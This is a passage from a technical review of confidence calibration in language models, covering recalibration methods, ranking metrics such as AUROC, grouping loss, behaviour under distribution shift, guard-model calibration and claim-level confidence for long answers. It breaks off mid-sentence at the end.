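Isotonic regression and binning create ties, and AUROC counts a tied pair of one right and one wrong answer as half. A tie therefore lowers the count by half a pair if the right answer was ranked higher, and raises it by half a pair if the wrong answer was. In the earlier isotonic example with eight answers, AUROC rises from 0.69 to 0.81 on the answers used for fitting, because the algorithm merges exactly those neighbours that are in the wrong order. On new answers, merging can also erase a real difference, and a single bin for all answers would bring AUROC down to 0.5. Histogram binning can also reverse the order of two bins if the higher one happens to have the lower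 accuracy.

A temperature has an exception of its own. With two options, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, so a temperature keeps the order of the questions. With more options, it can change that order:

| Logits | Top probability at $T = 1$ | Top probability at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, −10, −10 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The first question has three plausible alternatives to the leading option, and all three gain probability as the temperature rises. The second has only one. The model's answers stay the same, but the second answer now has the higher confidence. This helps separate right answers from wrong ones only if the model is right more often on questions like the second.

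| Method | Can it change the ranking of answers? |
|---|---|
| Platt scaling, beta calibration, temperature on two options or a stated confidence | No, if the curve rises |
| Isotonic regression | Only by creating ties |
| Histogram binning | By creating ties, and sometimes by reversing bins |
| One temperature on three or more options, including DACA, SupportCal and Dual-Align | Yes, through the number and strength of the rivals |
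| Vector scaling, a separate temperature for each token | Yes |
| BaseCal | Yes, because each answer gets a new score |
| Mixing weights or logits | Yes, and the answers can change too |
| Ensembles, altered prompts, agreement between samples | Yes |
| Trained estimators | Yes |

A method that can change the ranking can also make it worse.

### The ranking before and after tuning

Luo, Wang and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA. Comparing them shows fairly directly how preference tuning affects the ranking of answers by confidence. DACA fits a single temperature, so it mainly corrects the scale of the confidence scores. CAPE can change the ranking more freely because it averages over reordered options. The figures are Brier scores.

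| Training so far | Uncorrected | DACA | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.237 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.282 | 0.212 | 0.233 |
| SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards | 0.282 | 0.212 | 0.234 |

DPO worsened the Brier score by 0.045, and rescaling with a single temperature removed the whole increase. If accuracy hardly changed between stages, DPO barely damaged the ranking of this model's answers. This is good evidence for the first view, but it comes from one model and one test, and it doesn't show how SFT affected the base model's ranking.

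CAPE's result after SFT suggests a small gain from reordering. Its Brier score is slightly lower than DACA's even though its ECE is higher (0.075 against 0.046), so the gain must come from better resolution or better answers. After DPO, CAPE's ECE is 0.156, and that calibration error outweighs any such gain.

Tuned models' probabilities help predict which answers are right. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, with two prompt wordings. They used the probability a model gave its chosen letter as its confidence. The table shows averages for eight of the models.

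| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6 | 0.573 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6 | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2 | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 0.757 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), while calibration error showed no clear relation to accuracy. Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts uncertainty information without erasing it. Their data support the weaker claim that much of the information survives, but they tested no base models, so they could not measure how much was lost. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo are equally accurate but differ in AUROC by 0.16, so something other than ability also affects AUROC, possibly how each developer tuned its model.

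Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found a case in which further training did reverse the ranking. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. One learned from a larger model's correct solutions (SFT), one from rewards for right answers, and one from the larger model's token probabilities on solutions the smaller model had generated (distillation).

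Their confidence score is the average negative log-probability of the few most likely next tokens, which is high when one token is much more likely than the others. With two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.69, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. They computed the score before any reasoning to test whether it predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote. They also averaged it over each complete solution and took the vote using only the most confident tenth of the solutions to each problem.

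| Further training | AUROC before reasoning, MATH500 | AUROC before reasoning, four tests | Accuracy, all solutions vote (%) | Accuracy, top tenth votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 0.594 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| SFT | 0.580 | 0.526 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.255 | 0.320 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| Distillation | 0.734 | 0.644 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

After reinforcement learning, the model was more confident at the start of problems it went on to fail than of those it solved, giving an AUROC of 0.255. An increasing recalibration curve cannot repair this. A decreasing curve would raise the AUROC to 0.745, but a user would need labels to discover that the ranking was reversed.

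After reasoning, the same model had the most useful confidence. Filtering raised its accuracy by 5.4 points but lowered the accuracy of the SFT and distilled models. The two tasks differ because the first ranks problems and the second ranks solutions to the same problem. Li and colleagues also found that the usefulness of confidence changes over the course of a solution. After reinforcement learning, confidence becomes informative only once the model has committed to an approach. After distillation, it is useful early but can later be higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. An average over the whole solution mixes parts where confidence is informative with parts where it isn't, and no curve applied to that average can separate them.

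Training rewarded these models for correct answers, not for matching human preferences, and it started from a model that was already instruction-tuned. The contest sets have few problems, so the larger MATH500 deserves more weight. The experiment shows that post-training can damage the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, while the Llama experiment suggests that DPO does not have to.

### Testing whether a gain is more than a change of scale

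To test whether an improvement to a model is only a change of scale, one can apply the same calibration curve to the model before and after the improvement and see whether the gain disappears. Nikas and colleagues did this for seven instruct models, using a measure that combines calibration with usefulness for decisions. Steering, which adds a direction associated with ambiguous sentences to the model's hidden states, kept its gain for only one of the seven. Fine-tuning often still helped after calibration, so it had evidently added information that a curve could not.

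*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) ran a similar control on three small instruct models, adding its own calibration step to rival methods that had none. It describes the rivals' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones as largely intrinsic, needing little adjustment afterwards. This fits the proof above, since most calibration steps don't change the ranking of answers.

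Some repairs from the third and fourth views improve the ranking, as the earlier AUROC results for CaliDist and APRICOT showed. Both methods used labels. Hu and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE for merged models, but neither metric measures whether merging improves how well confidence ranks the answers. *CALIBER* reports that methods which improve only ECE or only AUROC can make the other worse.

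### Accuracy above a fixed threshold

The BaseCal and DACA papers both present selective prediction as a benefit of their methods. Tan, Yang and colleagues plot accuracy on TriviaQA for answers with confidence above thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and BaseCal-Proj is more accurate than the uncorrected model at every threshold. Luo, Wang and colleagues report the same pattern for DACA on MedMCQA, with gains that grow as the threshold rises.

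Such a plot can show a gain even when the ranking has not changed. Suppose an uncorrected model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.99, and 85 of them are right. It gives another 100 a confidence of 0.97, and 35 of those are right. A threshold of 0.8 keeps all 200 answers, with an accuracy of 60%. If a correction curve maps 0.99 to 0.85 and 0.97 to 0.35, the same threshold keeps only the first 100, with an accuracy of 85%. But a threshold of 0.98 on the original confidences would have kept the same 100 answers. A fair test compares accuracy at equal coverage, but the two plots show accuracy by threshold.

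For DACA, most of the gain probably comes from rejecting more answers, because a single temperature can change how answers rank by confidence only through differences in their competing options. BaseCal could improve the ranking, and its Brier scores allow an indirect check. When two methods score the same answers and have similar ECE, most of any difference in Brier score must come from resolution. The table compares BaseCal-Proj with a single temperature. For TriviaQA, that temperature was fitted on labels. For MMLU, it is DACA's temperature, because fitting on labels left large errors for two of the three models.

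| Model and test | ECE, temperature | Brier, temperature | ECE, BaseCal-Proj | Brier, BaseCal-Proj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.023 | 0.170 | 0.039 | 0.185 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.090 | 0.185 | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| Olmo2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.029 | 0.194 | 0.031 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.047 | 0.180 | 0.034 | 0.150 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.070 | 0.162 | 0.089 | 0.166 |
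| Olmo2-7B, MMLU | 0.056 | 0.190 | 0.053 | 0.177 |

On TriviaQA, the dataset in the selective-prediction plot, BaseCal-Proj does not rank Llama's or Olmo's answers visibly better than temperature scaling does. On MMLU, it seems to rank both models' answers better, Llama's by a clear margin. The base model may therefore provide information beyond the right scale for confidence, at least on multiple-choice questions.

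### Calibrated on average and wrong for a group

A model with an ECE of zero can also mislead users about identifiable kinds of question. Suppose a model answers every question about people's lives with 70% confidence, and half the questions are about famous people and half about obscure ones. If it gets 90% right for famous people and 50% for obscure ones, it is right 70% of the time overall, which matches its confidence. No recalibration curve can fix the mismatch within each group, because every answer has the same score and so gets the same corrected confidence.

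Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call the cost of such differences grouping loss. Let $S$ be the confidence, $C$ the accuracy among all answers with that confidence, $Q$ the true probability that the particular answer is right, and $Z$ the outcome, 1 or 0. The expected Brier score then splits into

$$\mathbb{E}(S-Z)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(S-C)^2}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(C-Q)^2}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(Q-Z)^2}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

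In the example, the calibration loss is zero and the grouping loss is 0.2², or 0.04. The last two terms add up to uncertainty minus resolution in the earlier formula, so telling the famous from the obscure would raise resolution by 0.04.

Nobody can observe $Q$ for a single answer, but one can divide the questions into regions and compare their accuracy at the same confidence. If answers with 70% confidence are right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another of equal size, the grouping loss at that confidence is at least 0.01. The method gives a lower bound because it misses differences within a region. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that binning can only increase the grouping loss, because it merges answers that had different confidences.

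Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied this to language models. They used a knowledge base to create about 10,000 questions each on birth dates, business founders and music composers. They measured confidence as either the probability the model stated or the agreement between its repeated answers. They found the regions by fitting a decision tree to the model's internal representations of the questions. The table shows the losses before and after isotonic regression. The published values count both outcomes, right and wrong, so the table halves them to match the formula.

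| Model, confidence and topic | Calibration loss, before | Grouping loss, before | Calibration loss, after | Grouping loss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, stated, composers | 0.473 | 0.048 | 0.000 | 0.046 |
| LLaMA-7B, agreement, composers | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B, agreement, composers | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Mistral-7B, agreement, birth dates | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

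Isotonic regression removes almost all of the calibration loss but leaves most of the grouping loss in the three rows on composers. It raises the estimated grouping loss in two of them, perhaps because it merges scores. Fitting a separate curve for each region reduces the grouping loss in the first row to 0.004.

The average grouping loss can be small even when calibration is very poor for some groups, because a group with few questions contributes little to the average. In the last row, the grouping loss was only 0.001 before correction, and the overall reliability diagram was close to the diagonal. When Chen and colleagues divided the same birth-date questions by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for questions about Americans and French people but very poor for questions about almost all Indian and Chinese people.

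### Decisions with fixed costs

Defenders of plain calibration reply that a ranking alone does not say where to stop trusting answers. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and declining to answer is worth 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is worth giving if

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 2$, the threshold is two thirds. The uncorrected model, with confidences of 0.99 and 0.97, would give all 200 answers, of which 120 are right and 80 wrong, and lose 40 points. With confidences corrected to 0.85 and 0.35, it would give only the first 100 answers and gain 85 − 30 = 55 points. If the penalty for an error rises to $c = 9$, the threshold becomes 0.9. The corrected model then gives no answers and scores zero, while the uncorrected one gives all 200 and loses 600 points. AUROC is 0.76 in every case,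 so the differences in score come entirely from the confidence scale.

On the many benchmarks that do not penalise wrong answers, $c$ is zero, so the threshold is also zero and confidence has no effect on the best decision.

Plaut and colleagues used this scoring rule with $c = 1$ and $c = 2$. They chose the threshold directly from 20 labelled questions, without calibrating the model first, and scores improved substantially. This weakens the argument for calibration when there is only one penalty. Calibration is more valuable when penalties differ between users or questions, because the same probability can be used with every threshold.

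Calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones are not substitutes for each other. In the example of famous and obscure people, with $c = 2$, a calibrated confidence of 70% is above the threshold, so the model answers every question and gains an average of 0.10 points per question. On average, it gains 0.70 points on questions about famous people and loses 0.50 on questions about obscure people. A model that could tell the two groups apart would answer only the questions about famous people and gain an average of 0.35 points per question, including the ones it skipped.

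## Whether a correction still holds on new subjects and shifted data

A correction reflects the model's accuracy on the data used to fit it. Suppose a model scores every answer either 0.99 or 0.95. A user fits a curve on 200 questions, where the model gets 75% right, then applies it to 200 questions on another subject, where the model gets 30% right.

| Score | Right answers, fitting data | Corrected confidence | Right answers, new subject | Accuracy, new subject |
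|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 36 of 64 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 60 of 100 | 0.60 | 24 of 136 | 0.18 |

The curve lowers the ECE from 0.22 to zero on the fitting data and from 0.66 to 0.40 on the new subject. The correction still helps on the new subject, but only 56% of the answers marked 90% confident there are right.

The ranking has not suffered. In both subjects, 60% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones have the higher score, so the AUROC is 0.70 in both. Only the proportion of right answers has changed, from $a_{\text{old}}$ to $a_{\text{new}}$, and in this special case Bayes' rule gives an exact repair:

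$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{a_{\text{new}}/(1-a_{\text{new}})}{a_{\text{old}}/(1-a_{\text{old}})}$$

The last factor is 1/7 in the example, which lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.56 and one of 0.60 to 0.18. The user needs only the accuracy on the new subject, and could typically estimate it to within 6 or 7 percentage points by grading fifty answers. Knowing the accuracy is not enough when the shift also changes how the scores of right and wrong answers are spread, as real shifts often do.

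### New subjects, new formats and new models

A new subject mainly changes how often the model is right. A new question format also changes what the score measures, because the probability of an option letter behaves differently from the mean token probability of a sentence. A new model version can change both accuracy and scores, even on the same questions.

A correction fitted on one format can worsen calibration on another. Xie and colleagues fitted scaling-binning on general instructions and tested it on multiple-choice and factual questions. It raised the ECE in five of nine tests and lowered it by at most 0.009 in the others. For Qwen-7B-Chat on TriviaQA, the ECE rose from 0.272 to 0.320 and the Brier score from 0.311 to 0.431.

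The problem predates chat models. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested image and text classifiers on data that differed more and more from the training data. A temperature fitted on unshifted data worked well on unshifted test data but helped much less as the shift grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks generally worked better under shift.

### Fitting on one question set and testing on another

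Tan and colleagues tested how well two corrections transfer between four sets of short factual questions: SQuAD, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. They fitted each correction on one set and tested it on another. One was a temperature fitted to labelled answers, and the other was BaseCal-Proj, the linear map that imitates the base model's hidden states without using labels.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, applying a temperature fitted on one dataset to another raised ECE by 0.089 on average, while the map's average ECE changed by less than 0.001. The temperature's largest increase across the three models Tan and colleagues tested was 0.216. They explain that the temperature adapts to the model's accuracy on the fitting set, which differs between sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The map learns how one model's hidden states relate to another's without using accuracy.

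A stable error can still be large. When the fitting and test questions came from the same set, the map's ECE for Llama was 0.25 on Natural Questions and averaged 0.20 over the four sets, compared with 0.06 for the labelled temperature and 0.38 without correction.

Adding the average increase of 0.089 to the temperature's error of 0.06 gives about 0.15. If the published average also counts the four cases in which the fitting and test sets are the same, the true increase is larger and the shifted error is about 0.18. Either way, a temperature fitted on a different question set had a lower average error than the map, which stayed at 0.20. The map's advantage is that its error on a given set hardly depends on where its training questions came from.

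The questions in all four sets have brief factual answers, and the prompts have the same form. The experiment therefore tests whether the correction holds on new questions, but not in a new format.

### Predicting a temperature for a new task

A user with no labels for a new task may still have its questions. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, train a small network to predict a temperature from questions alone. Training uses many tasks with known answers and repeats three steps:

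1. Choose a task and draw a batch of its questions.
2. Feed the language model's last hidden state for each question into the network, which outputs one number per question. The average of these numbers is the temperature for the batch.
3. Compute the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers at that temperature, and adjust the network to reduce it. A mild penalty discourages temperatures far from 1.

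For a new task with $N$ unlabelled questions and hidden states $h_i$, the temperature is

$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \psi(h_i)$$

where $\psi$ is the trained network. The language model's answers do not change, and Shen and colleagues report that the method slows it by only about 0.5%.

The method can work because a model's overconfidence varies with the kind of question, and its hidden states carry information about that kind. For a new task, the method has to detect a similarity to some of the training tasks. Increasing the number of training tasks from five to ten improved the results sharply, and adding more brought smaller gains.

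Shen and colleagues compared the method with a single temperature fitted on the other tasks and with one fitted on the test task's own labels. For MMLU and BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, they held out one task at a time. For MRQA, a collection of reading-comprehension datasets, they trained on six and tested on six others, asking the model whether its own free-form answer was correct. The table shows average ECE and also includes CAPE, which averages over reordered options and needs no fitting.

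| Model and test | Uncorrected | CAPE | Temperature, other tasks | Thermometer | Temperature, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.196 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, MRQA | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-bench | 0.192 | 0.176 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

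On MMLU, Thermometer comes close to a temperature fitted on the subject's own labels. Neither could do much better, because with so few questions per subject, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.05 to 0.07. But for Llama on BIG-bench and MRQA, Thermometer barely differs from the ordinary borrowed temperature.

The borrowed temperature is a strong method. Fitted on 56 other MMLU subjects, it removes more than half of Llama's calibration error on the remaining one. A temperature fitted on many tasks is less likely to be badly wrong for a new task than one fitted only on TriviaQA. The borrowed temperature also beats CAPE in four of the five rows, so the advantage that Ovadia and colleagues found for averaging separately trained networks does not carry over to averaging one model's answers across several orderings of the options. One model may repeat more of its errors across orderings than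 separately trained networks repeat of each other's.

Shen and colleagues also varied the number of labels available for the new MMLU subject. A temperature fitted on fewer than about thirty labels did worse than Thermometer. With more labels, fitting the temperature directly on them is the better choice.

Temperatures predicted for Llama-2-7B-Chat also improved the calibration of the larger 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions on MMLU. This suggests that a correction might still work after a model update, but the three versions came out together and had similar training. A later release with different tuning would be a harder test.

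### Errors that cancel between subjects

A correction can fail on new data when the mix of subjects changes, even if the model's accuracy and confidence on each subject stay the same. Suppose a model answers 100 mathematics questions and 100 history questions, all with 80% confidence, and gets 65 and 95 right. The two errors cancel, so the pooled ECE is zero. If a new user asks nine mathematics questions for every history question, accuracy falls to 68% and the model becomes overconfident by 12 points.

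Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found this pattern in real models. In one example, the ECE was 0.02 for five MMLU subjects combined but higher for each subject separately. For LLaMA-65B, the pooled ECE over all 57 subjects was lower than the ECE of most individual subjects. Part of that difference arises because small samples inflate ECE and each subject has far fewer questions than the whole test. The authors acknowledge that small samples make the MMLU curves jagged, and report the same pattern on XNLI, which tests logical relations between sentences and has larger groups.

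Their remedy predicts a correction curve for a "slice", meaning one domain or a mixture of several. A fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model is given 20 unlabelled questions from the slice and predicts, for each of ten confidence thresholds, the accuracy of all answers above it. Subtraction then gives the accuracy between two thresholds. For example, if 100 answers have confidence above 0.8 and 80% of them are right, there are 80 right answers. If 60 of those 100 have confidence above 0.9 and 90% of the 60 are right, 54 of the right answers are above 0.9. The other 40 answers therefore include 80 − 54 = 26 right ones, an accuracy of 65%.

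Li, Khandelwal and Guu trained the predictor on 20,000 artificial slices, built by mixing labelled domains in random proportions. The training loss penalized overestimates of accuracy five times as much as underestimates, because an estimate that is too high lets wrong answers through. The table shows the average ECE on new slices.

| Model and test | Uncorrected | Temperature, all domains | Temperature, 20 labels from the slice | Predicted curve |
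|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2-Large, MMLU | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.053 |
| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
| PaLM2-Large, XNLI | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.094 | 0.045 |

A temperature fitted to only 20 labels does worse than no correction. The predicted curve, which uses 20 questions without their labels, does better, but its gains are modest. The true curve for each slice would have lowered the error to between 0.009 and 0.016.

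These slices are new mixtures of familiar domains. For a harder test, the authors held out ten XNLI domains and chose a confidence threshold above which 90% of answers should be right. The threshold from the predicted curve met that target on 74% of the slices, compared with 63% for a threshold from the pooled training data. For a 95% target, the rates were 69% and 38%. The authors left models tuned with RLHF to future work, so they did not test whether the method helps repair preference-tuned models.

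### Calibration within groups

Another approach asks for calibration inside each group from the start. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) calls the usual requirement "average-case" calibration, because it averages over all questions and answers, and replaces it with a requirement on groups of question-and-answer pairs. Multicalibration is a requirement of the same kind for groups that may overlap. For every group $g$ and every confidence $p$,

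$$P(\text{right} \mid c = p,\; g) = p$$

A question can then belong to both "mathematics" and "needs high-school knowledge", and the confidence has to be calibrated for each group. If it is, it stays calibrated when the mix of groups changes, as long as accuracy at each confidence level stays the same within each group. In the earlier example, confidences of 65% for mathematics and 95% for history would stay calibrated for any mixture of the two.

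Prompts do not come with group labels, so *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) creates groups by clustering prompts with similar meanings or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Because groups overlap, correcting one can disturb another, so the basic algorithm works in rounds. It finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the error, shifts the confidence of those answers by their average error, and repeats until every remaining error is small.

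Some combinations contain very few answers, and the basic algorithm overfits them. Detommaso and colleagues therefore correct larger sets, such as all answers in a group with confidence below some value. They also fit a logistic curve to each set instead of applying a constant shift, and stop when the error on held-out data stops falling.

They tested these methods on four models of up to 13 billion parameters. The starting score was the probability that the model calls its own answer true. Averaged over 16 MMLU topics, the squared calibration error within a topic was 0.091 before correction. The basic algorithm lowered it to 0.041, the improved one to 0.023, and a single logistic curve that ignored the groups to 0.027. The improved algorithm beat that curve on all 16 topics, but usually by a small margin, so most of the gain came from ordinary recalibration.

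The guarantee covers only prompts like those in the calibration set. It does not cover a subject that belongs to none of the groups, and Detommaso and colleagues warn that it does not hold for prompts written by an adversary.

### Content moderation and adversarial prompts

Content moderation faces such adversaries. Guard models are language models that label a user's request, or another model's reply, as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on public test sets, calculating confidence from the relative probabilities of the two labels. The models are instruction-tuned classifiers rather than general assistants, but they also tend to be overconfident.

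Uncorrected calibration errors varied widely between datasets. Llama-Guard had an ECE of 0.09 on OpenAI's moderation set and 0.68 on the harmful requests in HarmBench. If it was overconfident throughout, it was right on at most 32% of the HarmBench requests. In that case, no temperature could have reduced the error below 0.18, because with two labels the model's confidence in its chosen label is always at least 50%.

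Attacks can also turn overconfidence into underconfidence. On requests disguised to get past safety measures, WildGuard had an ECE of 0.349 and an F1 score, which combines missed harmful requests with false alarms, of 92.8%. An F1 that high implies an accuracy of at least 86%, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.14 of the 0.349. The rest must come from correct decisions made with too little confidence. A temperature above 1, fitted on ordinary requests where the model is overconfident, would lower its confidence in those decisions even further.

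A guard model's calibration also depends on which model wrote the text. Llama-Guard's ECE was 0.105 on replies from Llama 2 and 0.494 on replies from Solar, while MD-Judge's stayed between 0.14 and 0.26 across the ten response models with results for both guards. An operator who replaces the assistant model may therefore need to recalibrate the guard.

Liu, Huang and colleagues compared several post-hoc repairs. Temperature scaling was more useful for judging replies. For judging requests, contextual calibration worked impressively well, and it needs no labelled data. It measures the model's bias with an input that has no content, then divides that bias out:

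$$p'_k \propto \frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(\text{empty input})}$$

If the guard gives an empty request an 80% probability of being unsafe, the correction lowers a real request's probability from 90% to 69%. It lowers 70% to 37%, which changes the label to safe. The method multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, like the adjustment for a new accuracy at the start of this section, but it takes the factor from the model's own bias. It can therefore move confidence in a label below 50%, which may explain its success on requests.

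### The methods under shift

The next table combines tests from this section and earlier ones. Each row gives the average ECE for one experiment, and the last column gives the same method's ECE when the fitting data matched the test data. Only rows with the same shift are directly comparable.

| Method | Shift between fitting and test | Uncorrected | Shifted | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 56 MMLU subjects to another | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
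| Thermometer | 56 MMLU subjects to another | 0.26 | 0.08 | – |
| CAPE | None, because it needs no fitting (MMLU) | 0.26 | 0.20 | – |
| Stated confidence, several samples | None, because it needs no fitting (MMLU) | 0.26 | 0.20 | – |
| One temperature | One short-answer set to another | 0.38 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.06 |
| BaseCal-Proj | One short-answer set to another | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One temperature | General instructions to multiple choice | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
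| CALM (also changes the model) | General instructions to multiple choice | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| One temperature | General instructions to three question sets | 0.30 | 0.26 | – |
| Scaling-binning | General instructions to three question sets | 0.30 | 0.31 | – |
| Adaptive temperatures | General instructions to three question sets | 0.30 | 0.13 | – |
| Predicted curve, LLaMA-65B | MMLU mixtures to new mixtures | 0.11 | 0.07 | – |
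| Adapter estimator | 16 question sets to MMLU | – | 0.11 | – |
| General estimator | Eight answering models to two others | – | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A single temperature transfers much better to new subjects than to new formats. A temperature fitted on other MMLU subjects or another short-answer set removed about half of the calibration error or more. One fitted on general instructions removed almost none of the error on multiple-choice questions and little on the three question sets.

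The two trained estimators were tested under different shifts. The general estimator of Xiao, Patil and colleagues was tested on new answering models but familiar kinds of question, while the adapters of Kapoor and colleagues were evaluated on a new test and had a much larger error. The designs also differ, but the results suggest that a trained estimator works better with a new answering model than with new questions. Testing the general estimator on subjects absent from its training data would settle this.

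## Confidence for single claims in long answers

Nearly all the corrections in earlier sections give one confidence to an answer that is right or wrong as a whole. But a biography or a medical report is usually partly right. A confidence of 70% in such a text could mean a 70% chance that every statement is true, or that about 70% of the statements are true. In either case, a user can't tell which statements to check. Researchers therefore split long answers into single checkable statements, called claims, and give each its own confidence.

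### Splitting, scoring and checking

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced the usual way to judge long text in *FActScore* (2023). A language model breaks the text into short statements, and a checker decides whether a source such as Wikipedia supports each one. If $A_y$ is the set of claims in answer $y$, its score is the share that the source $C$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}\{a \text{ is supported by } C\}$$

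As *OpenFActScore* (2025) points out, this assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself.

Calibration needs a confidence for each claim as well. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Split each answer into claims.
2. Give each claim a score from the model's probabilities, its other answers or its own judgement.
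3. Check each claim against the source and mark it true or false.
4. Fit a correction, such as a Platt or isotonic curve, to the claims from some of the answers.
5. Measure ECE, Brier score and AUROC over the claims from the remaining answers.

A new answer goes through the first two steps and then the fitted curve, without any checking.

Suppose a model writes: "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815. Her father was the poet Lord Byron. She translated an article on the Analytical Engine from German, and she died in 1862." The article was in French, and she died in 1852.

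| Claim | True? | Score | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in London | Yes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| She was born in 1815 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Her father was Lord Byron | Yes | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| She translated the article from German | No | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| She died in 1862 | No | 0.85 | 0.43 |

The last column comes from a Platt curve with $a = 1$ and $b = -2$, as if fitted to claims from other biographies. The curve lowers the average confidence from 93% to 70%, which is closer to the 60% of claims that are true. It also lowers the Brier score from 0.307 to 0.118. Five claims are too few to measure calibration, so researchers pool the claims from many answers.

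### Token probabilities that ignore wording

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that a model's uncertainty about a word can reflect uncertainty about which claim to make next or how to phrase it, as well as about the fact itself. Only uncertainty about the fact matters for fact-checking.

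Their score, claim-conditioned probability, looks at the ten most probable words at each position. A small entailment model compares the text ending in each alternative with the text as written. It sorts the alternatives into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it, and those that would start a different kind of claim. The score for the chosen word $x_j$ leaves out the last group:

$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{\text{same meaning}} P(x \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{\text{same meaning}} P(x \mid x_{<j}) + \sum_{\text{contradicting}} P(x \mid x_{<j})}$$

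After "Ada Lovelace died in", a model might give "1862" a probability of 0.45, "London" 0.40 and "1852" 0.15. "London" would begin a claim about the place of death rather than the year, so it is left out, and the score for "1862" is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. In "translated an article", the model might give "article" a probability of 0.60 and "paper" 0.40. The two words mean the same here, so their probabilities are added and "article" scores 1. The claim's confidence is the product of its words' scores, with function words such as "the" counting as 1.

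This deals with two problems from earlier sections. Filler tokens dominate an average, and differences in wording distort BaseCal's scores. The same calculation could, in principle, use the base model's probabilities.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the score on biographies of 100 famous people. For four models writing in English, its AUROC ranged from 0.58 for GPT-3.5 to 0.71 for Jais 13B, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the plain product of token probabilities. GPT-3.5's API returned only five alternatives per token, which may partly explain its low result. The entailment model added 3% to 8% to the running time, not counting the time needed to split the text. Fadeeva and colleagues did not calibrate the scores but note that a correction could be fitted afterwards.

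### Support in other answers

A user without token probabilities can sample more answers to the same prompt and see whether they support the claim. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compared each sentence of an answer with 20 further samples. One version uses an entailment model to estimate whether each sample $S^n$ contradicts the sentence $r_i$, and averages the results:

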